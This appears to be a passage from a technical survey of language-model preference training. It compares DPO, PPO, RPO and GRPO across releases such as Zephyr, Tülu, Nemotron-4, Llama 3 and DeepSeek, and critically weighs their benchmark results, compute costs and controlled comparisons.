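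A fall of 4 nats is often less serious than it sounds, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The average response in Llama 3's preference data had 284 tokens. If the fall were spread evenly over that many tokens, each would become about 1.4% less likely, which a reader might never notice. The damage is more serious if the fall is concentrated on a few tokens or continues through a long training run.

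The usual remedy is to add an ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second case above then has a higher loss than the first, because the chosen answer has become less likely. NVIDIA and Meta both did this, but gave the SFT loss very different weights.

### What DPO removes and what it assumes

PPO training needs four models, while DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Since the answers are fixed, a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance and then remove that model from memory. DPO generates no text during training, so it avoids the slowdown of about 20 times that Meta had to work around in Llama 2's PPO runs. It also has no critic, so developers don't have to choose λ.

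DPO has no critic, so it cannot assign credit to individual parts of an answer. It pushes up every token of the chosen answer equally, including any mistakes, and pushes down every token of the rejected answer equally, including the good parts. These errors may average out over enough varied pairs.

DPO still assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the annotators' choices. It also relies on the stored pairs to cover the kinds of answers that the policy might give. PPO computes the KL penalty on text that the policy has just written, so the penalty can reflect drift in any direction. DPO's loss uses the policy's probabilities only for the stored answers, so drift towards other kinds of answers changes the loss only through the probability that the stored answers lose.

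The parameter β also restrains a DPO policy less firmly than the derivation suggests. Most datasets contain one judgement per pair, and the loss treats it as certain. With β at 0.1, a gap of 5 nats between the two answers gives a loss of 0.47, and a gap of 50 nats gives 0.007. A larger gap always lowers the loss, whatever the value of β. In practice, much of the restraint comes from low learning rates and stopping after a few passes through the data.

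Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In a summarisation task, DPO's summaries had a win rate of about 61%, against 57% for PPO's. The models were far smaller, though, than the 70-billion-parameter model Meta was training with PPO in 2023.

### Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral Instruct

A team at Hugging Face released Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, in October 2023 (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts with four model answers each, all rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, they used the top-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Training runs took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

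On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 6.86. DPO's contribution is clearer from an ablation, in which the model scored 6.64 after SFT alone and 7.00 after one pass of DPO. When the team instead ran a second round of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers, the score fell to 6.19, which suggests that learning from the rejected answers mattered. OpenAI's InstructGPT comparisons lacked this kind of baseline, which uses the same ratings in another way.

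The evidence from AlpacaEval, a second benchmark with GPT-4 as judge, is much weaker. The win rate rose only from 85.65% to 86.07%, which is within the stated uncertainty of about 1.2 points, although Tunstall and colleagues describe a large increase on both benchmarks. GPT-4 had also rated the training data, so scores on both benchmarks partly reflect how well a model has learned GPT-4's preferences. The team acknowledges that GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it.

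Zephyr also showed that a DPO loss curve is of little use for judging model quality. After one pass through the data, the policy ranked every training pair correctly, which normally signals overfitting, but the best model came from three passes.

In November 2023, the Allen Institute for AI applied the same recipe to Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) reused Zephyr's dataset and settings, including a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and reported stable training at every size. The largest run took about seven days on a 512-core TPU system. Nathan Lambert co-wrote both papers, which may help explain why the second team adopted the recipe so quickly.

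At 70 billion parameters, DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 86.6% to 95.1% and the MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89. But the score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8, and the average over the paper's seven main evaluations fell from 73.8 to 72.1. The SFT and preference data were both mostly English, so different data might have prevented the loss. AlpacaEval answers also became about 40% longer, and Ivison and colleagues note that earlier work found a similar bias towards verbosity in RLHF.

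The team chose DPO because it was simple to implement, and suggested that it could train large models on human feedback "without the engineering complexity required by PPO". They listed a comparison with PPO at scale as future work, so they made this choice before measuring whether DPO gave better or worse results.

Mistral AI used DPO for Mixtral Instruct, the chat version of its Mixtral 8x7B model, in December 2023. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes the method in one sentence, as SFT on an instruction dataset followed by DPO on paired feedback. The model scored 8.30 on MT-Bench. On the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers, it had a rating of 1121, compared with 1077 for Llama 2-Chat 70B. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 44 points means winning about 56% of comparisons. The two models also had different base models and training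 data, so the gap can't be attributed to DPO.

### Nemotron-4 340B and the size of a preference

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, was almost five times the size of the largest Tülu 2 model. More than 98% of its SFT and preference data was synthetic. DPO doesn't use a reward model during training, but NVIDIA still needed one to label the preference pairs. It collected about 10,000 human-annotated examples to train the reward model, then used it to rank answers from several intermediate versions of Nemotron. For maths problems and instructions that a program could check, NVIDIA used the known answer or a checker instead.

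The DPO stage used 160,000 pairs. NVIDIA saw the falling likelihoods described above and also found that long training overfitted. Gains on MT-Bench usually came with lower scores on other tests, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The company added an SFT loss on the chosen answers, with a weight between 0.00001 and 0.001. It also used the reward model to select pairs whose chosen answer was good, not just better than the rejected one, because the SFT loss would otherwise have taught the policy to imitate mediocre answers.

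NVIDIA's second change was to the preference loss itself. DPO treats a narrow win and a rout alike, and keeps widening the gap between two answers even when both are good. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) gives the gap a target, which is the difference between the two answers' scores from the reward model:

policy's margin → η · (r(chosen) − r(rejected))

NVIDIA set η to 1 and measured the mismatch by converting both sides to probabilities with the sigmoid and taking the KL divergence between them. In the earlier example, where the policy's margin was 0.5, RPO narrows the margin if the reward scores differ by 0.2 and widens it if they differ by 2. If they differ by 0.5, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. DPO would widen the margin in all three cases.

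RPO still depends only on the difference between the two answers, so both could fall together without changing the loss. This may be why NVIDIA kept the SFT term, at the low end of its earlier range. NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO, each starting from the previous round's checkpoint and using it as the new reference model. The scores by stage were:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | RPO round 1 | RPO round 2 | RPO round 3 |
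|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO itself changed the scores very little. The first round of RPO brought most of the improvement, including a 16.5-point gain on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "answer in three paragraphs". But NVIDIA also changed the data for this round, using 300,000 pairs with a looser quality filter. Without a run of plain DPO on the same pairs, the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new loss.

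The IFEval result needs another caveat because the model was trained more directly for this test than for the others. NVIDIA built some of its training prompts from the instruction templates in the paper that introduced IFEval, and used a program to decide which answers had followed them. Gains in the later rounds were also less uniform than NVIDIA suggests, since the HumanEval score fell in the second round and the MT-Bench score fell in the third.

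### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta kept most of Llama 2's post-training cycle for Llama 3 but replaced PPO with DPO. The cycle ran for six rounds, each with new human comparisons. Annotators compared pairs of answers much as they had for Llama 2, but they could now also improve the answer they preferred, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback. The edited answer ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. General English made up about 82% of the comparisons, and coding about 7%.

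Starting from the pretrained model, Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far in which annotators had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". Leaving out the other pairs probably did little harm, since Llama 2's reward models had been barely above chance on pairs whose answers annotators rated as nearly equal. Meta also dropped Llama 2's margin for preference strength because it helped less as the data grew.

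Meta then used rejection sampling, typically generating 10 to 30 answers per prompt with the best checkpoint from the previous round. Sharing memory between answers to the same prompt more than doubled the speed of this step. Meta combined the selected answers with synthetic data and a small amount of human-curated data to form the SFT set. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on this set, then applied DPO using recent preference pairs. At each stage, it averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or settings.

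SFT started from the pretrained model in every round, so the previous chat model influenced the next one mainly through the data it generated. Any drift DPO had caused in the weights did not carry over directly. By contrast, each of NVIDIA's RPO rounds continued from the previous round's checkpoint.

Lambert and Timbers describe the Llama 3 recipe as having no online reinforcement learning and using the reward model only for filtering. Meta's description supports this, although Meta filtered with the reward model in data cleaning as well as in rejection sampling. It counted an example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if Llama 3 gave it full marks. The two methods often gave different results, and using both found more of the good examples in an internal test.

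Meta added another filter for code because early experiments had shown that training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own generated data did not help and could make it worse. The model wrote solutions to programming problems, and Meta ran them through a syntax checker and unit tests, returned any errors to the model for correction, and kept only the dialogues that passed, roughly a million. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but then corrected. These checks were very close to a verifiable reward, but Meta used them to choose SFT examples instead of as the reward in reinforcement learning.

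For DPO, Meta used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. It also made two changes to the standard loss. The first was to exclude formatting tokens, such as those that mark the end of an answer. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the standard loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta suspected that this conflict was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

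The second change was a likelihood term on the chosen answer with a coefficient of 0.2, partly to stop the answer's probability from falling. The term's strength depends on whether it sums or averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which Meta's description leaves out. In the example with a margin of 0.5, DPO pushes up the chosen answer's log-probability with a weight of about 0.04. If the likelihood term sums over tokens, its weight is 0.2 and it dominates. If it averages over them, as SFT losses often do, its weight for a 284-token answer is about 0.0007, and DPO's weight is more than 50 times larger.

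The developers' settings for DPO varied widely:

| Setting | Zephyr | Tülu 2 | Nemotron-4 340B | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | Various other models | Various other models | Intermediate Nemotron models | Recent Llama 3 models |
| Main source of preferences | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Reward model and checkers | Human annotators |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
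| β | 0.1 | As Zephyr | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.1 |
| Weight of SFT term | None | None | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.2 |

Meta's learning rate was 20 times Zephyr's, which is surprising given how much trouble high rates had caused DPO's first users. Meta doesn't explain the choice. A large batch or the likelihood term might have made the higher rate workable, but Meta's account of the DPO stage omits the batch size.

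The source of the answers probably matters more than any of these settings. Zephyr learned from text written by other models, some of it unlike anything Zephyr would have produced. Meta trained the reward model on preference data from every round but used mainly the latest batches for DPO, because they were closer to what the current policy would write. With such pairs, DPO trains the policy to favor some of its own likely answers over others. If a fault disappears after round two, the pairs in round three no longer include it, and annotators can move on to harder prompts, as Meta had them do.

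This makes Llama 3's DPO closer to online training than the original method, but still far from it. Within a round, the policy trains on a fixed set of pairs and moves away from the models that generated them. Meta refreshed the data six times, whereas Llama 2's PPO stage generated new answers in each of its 200 to 400 iterations. But each Llama 3 refresh also added new human judgements, while only a frozen reward model scored Llama 2's new answers.

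### Meta's case against PPO

Meta wrote that it had also experimented with PPO and similar on-policy algorithms. By its account, DPO needed less computing power to train large models and gave better results, most clearly on tests of following instructions, such as IFEval. Unlike the Tülu 2 team, Meta had tried both methods, and it had already used PPO to train a released model.

The compute claim is plausible. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs 2 operations per parameter to read or write a token and 6 to train on it. DPO trains the policy and runs the reference model, which takes 8 operations per parameter for each answer token. PPO also has to generate the answer, score it and train a critic. This brings the total to about 20 if all four models are the same size, or about 10 if the reward model and critic are very small, as they were relative to the largest InstructGPT. By this count,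 DPO uses 20% to 60% fewer operations per answer than PPO.

The practical saving is probably larger, because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware inefficiently. The problem is worse for large models. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. PPO at that scale would have meant coordinating up to four such models across many machines while switching between generation and training.

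But the whole recipe still involved a lot of generation. By the same rule, sampling and scoring 10 to 30 answers to a prompt takes 40 to 120 operations per parameter for each token of answer length, several times the computation of one PPO pass over that prompt. As with Llama 2's rejection sampling, Meta could do this work before training began. So DPO's advantage here was as much about when and where the computing happened as about the amount. Meta gives no GPU-hours for either method, so outsiders can't check how much computing DPO saved.

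Meta gave much less evidence for its claim about quality. It published no scores or settings from its PPO runs and no ablation comparing the two algorithms. It also didn't say which model size it used, whether PPO started from the same SFT checkpoint, or how long anyone spent tuning it. DPO needed two modifications before Meta was satisfied with it, and readers can't tell whether PPO got similar attention. The claim is therefore an assertion, though it is good evidence of what Meta's team believed, and the team had information that outsiders lack.

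NVIDIA's results also make it doubtful that DPO is inherently good for IFEval. At 340 billion parameters, DPO raised NVIDIA's score by only 0.3 points over SFT, and the large gain came later, with a different loss and more data. If DPO did beat PPO on this benchmark at Meta, the training signal is one possible reason. IFEval tests details such as whether an answer has exactly three paragraphs, which a reward model trained on general preferences may well miss. Annotators comparing two answers can notice these details, and DPO trains directly on their comparisons, whereas PPO uses them only through the reward model. Giving PPO a program that checks the instructions would have removed this disadvantage and shown whether the algorithm or the reward was the problem.

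## Controlled comparisons of PPO and DPO, 2024 to 2025

Meta published no scores to support its statement that DPO had performed better than PPO for Llama 3. During 2024, several research groups compared the methods by using each to train the same base model on the same preference data. Two comparisons found that PPO performed slightly better on most chat tasks and had a larger advantage on programming. A third, run during the development of Tülu 3, found that the methods performed about equally well, but DPO required far less compute.

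### Answers that the preference data leaves out

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, turned DPO's reliance on stored answers into a formal argument against it. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The data contains one pair, in which A beats B. The DPO loss is then

log(1 + (b/a)^β)

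where a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B. The loss reaches its minimum when b is zero, whatever the policy does with C. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore fits the data perfectly, although nobody has ever judged C. PPO could not end up there, because the KL penalty becomes infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues prove the general version: with perfect optimisation, every policy that PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach.

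The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. A real language model gives no answer a probability of exactly zero, and developers stop DPO long before the loss reaches its minimum. To test whether the drift occurs in training, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of some answers that the data did not cover, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some of these answers too high, but the KL penalty kept PPO's policy away from them.

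The study then trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a public dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and safety. The starting model had been fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, so its answers were quite unlike those in the dataset. After DPO, 55.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from SafeRLHF first raised the share of safe answers after DPO to 71.8%. Removing the pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%.

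DPO improved most when it trained on the policy's own new answers, labeled by a reward model. After four rounds of this iterative DPO, 99.9% of answers were safe, but the model scored −2.96 for helpfulness, while PPO from the same starting point scored 4.47. PPO's results also depended on which pairs of answers were used. When Xu and colleagues removed every pair whose answers were both safe or both unsafe, the PPO model often refused to answer, and its helpfulness fell to −8.04.

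### Dialogue, programming and the details of PPO

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, again with Llama 2 7B. A reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.718 to PPO's answers, 0.678 to iterative DPO's, 0.611 to DPO's and 0.532 to the SFT model's. A direct comparison of PPO and DPO on 100 prompts was less decisive. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO by 45% to 29%, though they agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of the comparisons.

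The gap was wider in programming. On APPS, a set of programming problems with tests, PPO received a reward of 10 if the generated program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and used the same tests to sort them into pairs. They started from three sizes of Code Llama and measured the share of introductory problems that each model solved within five attempts:

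| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every size but improved on SFT only for the two larger models. On CodeContests, a harder set, the 34B model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO it solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code.

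The fall from 15.2% to zero suggests that the training run broke the model. Xu and colleagues don't list among their settings an SFT term like those NVIDIA and Meta had added to DPO. Their result is a good reason to be wary of using unmodified DPO on stored programs, but it doesn't show how Meta's version would have done.

PPO was just as fragile before tuning. With a batch size of 64, it cut the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, much as Meta had whitened Llama 2's reward scores, brought the score back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and updating the reference model as a moving average of the policy's weights raised it to 44.4%. A team that tried only a basic version of PPO on programming would therefore have concluded that it was much worse than DPO. In dialogue, the same three changes raised the score only from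 0.706 to 0.718, so their absence would have been hard to notice.

### The same pairs for both methods

When Ivison and colleagues released Tülu 2 in 2023, they left a comparison of DPO with PPO for later. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the 13-billion-parameter version of that model. They chose five preference datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 examples, the size of UltraFeedback. On each dataset, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO. For PPO, they fitted the reward model to the same preference pairs and took the prompts from the same dataset. They had tuned both methods in pilot runs, which makes this the most even-handed of the comparisons.

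Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It led by 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. On AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges chat answers with a correction for length, it led by 3.4. But these averages hide large differences between datasets. Subtracting DPO's scores from PPO's gives:

| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
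|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question-and-answer site) | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by chatbot users) | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF (paid annotators) | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

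PPO's lead on safety comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena dataset, without which PPO would be 0.2 points behind. Training on Chatbot Arena votes made the model less safe with both methods, but less so with PPO. Similarly, most of PPO's reasoning lead comes from Nectar. Its coding lead is more consistent, since PPO was ahead on all five datasets. Part of this lead arises because training with DPO on StackExchange and on Nectar lowered the coding score below the SFT model's, while PPO kept it slightly above.

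Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely than DPO models to reason step by step on maths problems, even without examples in the prompt. This might explain some of PPO's gain on reasoning. PPO can reinforce a behaviour that appears in a few of the policy's own answers, whereas DPO can learn it only if it distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones in the dataset.

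A lead of 0.7 points is close to the noise in a single run. Ivison and colleagues give PPO's average on UltraFeedback as 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in an appendix that describes the same setup. The better evidence for PPO is that it came out ahead on all five datasets, and the authors report that the average difference was statistically significant. They later repeated the test with Llama 3 8B, where PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1. (One sentence in their paper says that DPO did better in this test, but their table of results has PPO ahead.)

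The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets, and some of them left the model worse than the SFT model, which scored 56.8. The method of turning ratings into pairs also mattered. UltraFeedback contains an overall rating for each answer and separate ratings for aspects such as truthfulness. Ranking answers by the average of the separate ratings raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, which equals PPO's average gain of 0.7 points.

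PPO also took much longer to train. The PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days on a large TPU system, and training the reward model took about 10 hours, while DPO took nine hours. Generating answers took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. Ivison and colleagues cut a 60-hour run to 12 hours by generating answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, so later updates used answers from a slightly outdated policy. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost exactly DPO's score on the same data, so PPO's lead on this dataset seems to have depended on using the slower setup.

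### What Tülu 3 paid for each method

The Allen Institute compared PPO and DPO again while building Tülu 3. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an early test on UltraFeedback, starting from an SFT checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. DPO scored 55.2, and PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5 with two values of β. SimPO, a related loss that needs no reference model, did worse. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the checkpoint, with a best score of 57.3.

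Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. In ordinary DPO, an average gain of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 4 nats for a 400-token answer, so the policy can widen the margin more easily when the chosen answer is longer. Dividing by length removes this advantage. It also changes the scale of β, so the team used 5 where others had used 0.1.

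In the early test, the team tried six settings of length-normalised DPO, which scored from 46.8 to 57.3, but only two settings of PPO and one of ordinary DPO, so the methods did not have equal chances to score well. Reducing training from three passes to one was alone enough to raise the score of length-normalised DPO from 53.4 to 57.3, a bigger difference than any between PPO and ordinary DPO in the test.

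Later in the project, the team ran a more careful comparison, training a reward model on one of its own preference mixes and running PPO on the same prompts that DPO used. PPO's average was slightly lower than DPO's. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two nodes, while a DPO run took about four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many node-hours. PPO also requires training a reward model, which took nine hours on eight GPUs for the final 8-billion-parameter model.

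The team had trained its reward model only once, without tuning it, and wrote that more tuning or compute might well have improved PPO. It chose DPO for preference training because it "seems more economical" with limited resources. The test supports that reason, since the team saw no gain in quality from PPO that would justify the extra resources. No other developer's report from this period compares the two methods' quality and use of resources so clearly.

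The same team still used PPO for its final RLVR stage, which trained on maths problems and precise instructions. DPO had no advantage in data collection there, because a checker can score any new answer at almost no cost. The team left out reward-model scores because adding them to the checker's reward made the results noisier.

### The same loss on stored and fresh answers

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) kept the loss fixed and changed only the source of the answers. Both versions used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the chosen and rejected answers towards a fixed target. The offline version trained on stored pairs. The online version trained on the current policy's own answers, ranked by a preference model trained on the same stored pairs, so it used no extra human judgements.

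Tang and colleagues compared policies trained online and offline at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither kind could score higher just by moving further from it. Online training generally gave better answers at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat. Tuning probably doesn't explain the difference, because they used fixed settings for the online runs and searched over many for the offline ones.

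They then tested possible explanations for the gap. Neither the narrower range of the stored answers nor their lower quality explained it convincingly, and larger policies did not close it. Offline policies were better than online ones at picking the preferred answer from a stored pair, but worse at writing answers. Zephyr's developers had seen a similar mismatch. Offline training did improve when it used pairs written by a model close to the starting policy.

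These experiments used a second preference model to evaluate the answers, not new human judgements. The policies were T5 models, which were much weaker than the best models of 2024. Tang and colleagues also did not match the compute used for online and offline training, and online training needs more.

In *Tulu 3*, DPO gave better results with preference pairs that included an answer from the team's own SFT model than with pairs written entirely by other models. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compares online DPO with GRPO. The two performed about equally well, and both did significantly better than offline DPO, on tasks with and without checkable answers. Semi-online DPO, which updates the model that generates the answers only periodically, came close to both.

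If these results hold more widely, much of PPO's apparent advantage over DPO comes from training on fresh answers. Developers could then get most of that benefit with DPO's simpler loss, without alternating between generation and training at every step. PPO may also work less well than DPO with old answers, because it relies on a critic and DPO does not. When Ivison and colleagues first tried large batches, the critic learned too slowly to give the policy reliable advantage estimates, and training was unstable until they recomputed the critic's predictions for every small batch.

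### When a separate reward model helps

PPO uses a reward model, which online DPO with human labels does not need. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) worked out when this extra stage helps. With unlimited data, that depends on what each model can represent. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best behaviour, both methods reach the same policy, as DPO's derivation implies.

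If the policy is instead too limited, PPO with a good reward model can still reach the best behaviour the policy is capable of, whereas DPO may settle on something worse, and new preference pairs do not always correct this. If the reward model is the limited one, its errors distort PPO training, and DPO has the advantage. When both are limited, either method can perform better.

When data is limited, a reward model usually has an advantage over a DPO policy because it only has to score finished answers. The DPO policy has to learn something more complicated from the same pairs, which is how promising the rest of the answer is after every token. Shi and colleagues show this for a task with two-token answers, in which only k of an answer's d features affect its reward. With n pairs, the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k · log(d) / n, but DPO's shrinks only in proportion to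 d / n. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, and 10,000 pairs, those expressions come to about 0.007 and 0.1, though constant factors could change the ratio between the actual errors.

Shi and colleagues checked the prediction with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on samples of 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. The separately trained reward model ranked answers better than the DPO policy when there were few pairs. The experiments are small, and the mathematics covers only simplified models. The theory is also hard to apply, because a developer can't easily tell which of its models is the limiting one. They cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO* as a case where PPO beat DPO with a good reward model. Yet PPO also beat DPO there with a reward model that scored only 61.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two answers. Guessing would score about 50.

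### Why Meta found the opposite

The scores that Ivison and colleagues published fit Meta's claim about IFEval better than their headline result suggests. PPO led DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 0.1 in the instruction-following category, which covers AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval. They also write that PPO tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1. If the category score is a plain average of the three, PPO must have trailed DPO on IFEval by about three points or more.

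Their longer PPO run showed the same pattern. The AlpacaEval 2 score was still rising after three passes through the prompts, whereas the IFEval score peaked after half a pass and then fell. So the two teams may agree about IFEval, and the choice of benchmark probably explains part of the conflict. It does not explain Meta's more general statement that DPO performed better.

The experiments best isolate the effect of refreshed data, because Tang and colleagues changed only the source of the answers. Most academic comparisons gave DPO a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas Meta collected new ones in each of Llama 3's six rounds. In the dialogue test by Xu and colleagues, iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO, so PPO's lead should shrink under Meta's recipe. But none of this work gives a reason to expect fresher pairs to put DPO ahead. If Meta's result was real, something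 else must have contributed.

According to the theory, a poor reward model could make PPO perform worse than DPO. Ivison and colleagues tested this by running PPO with four reward models of different sizes and training data. PPO's averages ranged from 61.6 to 62.8, all above DPO's 61.0, and the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the lowest of them. Meta's reward model may still have missed the details that IFEval checks.

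Xu and colleagues found PPO better after putting most of their effort into it, and the Tülu 3 team found DPO slightly better after putting most of its effort into DPO. Tuning could have produced either result. It changed PPO's score by 26 points in one programming test and length-normalised DPO's by more than 10 in Tülu 3's testing. It can also reverse a comparison between datasets. When the Tülu 3 team trained its 70-billion-parameter model with DPO on two preference mixes, the first mix scored higher at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ (72.7 to 71.1), and the second scored higher at 2 × 10⁻⁷ (74.4 to 71.2). Without Meta's PPO settings, outsiders cannot separate the effect of tuning from that of the algorithm.

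Scale is the least tested explanation. None of these studies compared PPO with DPO above 34 billion parameters, and Llama 3's largest model had 405 billion. Within the range they tested, DPO gained no advantage over PPO as models grew. PPO's gain over SFT on programming increased with model size, and the gap between online and offline training persisted in larger policies. Scale could still have mattered at Meta by limiting how much tuning was practical. If one PPO run takes as much compute as 14 DPO runs, a team with a fixed compute budget will try far fewer PPO settings, and each attempt takes the most compute on the largest models.

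## GRPO at DeepSeek, from DeepSeekMath to R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, also started with DPO. It trained its first general chat models with SFT and then DPO, according to its January 2024 report. A month later, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train a maths model with 7 billion parameters. The company then used GRPO for its general models DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), and for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), which made the algorithm widely known.

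GRPO is PPO without the critic. Shao and colleagues removed the critic because it is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to train. The reward model normally scores only the finished answer, but the critic has to make an accurate prediction at every token.

### One GRPO update

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G answers, and a reward model or a checker scores them. The group's average score then does the critic's job of setting a baseline. The advantage of answer i is

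A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage, so it raises the probability of all the tokens in the correct answer, including any that contributed nothing.

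If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula then divides zero by zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator.) The policy learns nothing from the rewards for that problem, although generating the answers took as much computing as usual. Groups with no correct answers are common on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 answers will be all wrong 44% of the time, and a group of 64 less than 4% of the time. A developer can reduce the waste by using larger groups or by choosing problems that the policy sometimes solves.

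Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight. In a group of 16, a single correct answer has an advantage of +3.87 and a single wrong answer has −3.87. The division also makes the scale of the rewards irrelevant, and subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all of them. Shao and colleagues note that this normalization suits reward models, which developers usually train on comparisons between answers to the same question.

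The disadvantage is that GRPO can amplify trivial differences in score. Four essays with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get the same advantages as four essays with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the reward model can't reliably distinguish the first four essays, GRPO trains on noise as strongly as it would on real differences in quality.

GRPO's update uses the same clipped objective as PPO. The original version averages this objective over the tokens in each answer and then over the group, so a token in a 1,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of one in a 100-token answer. Other developers later tried to remove this side effect.

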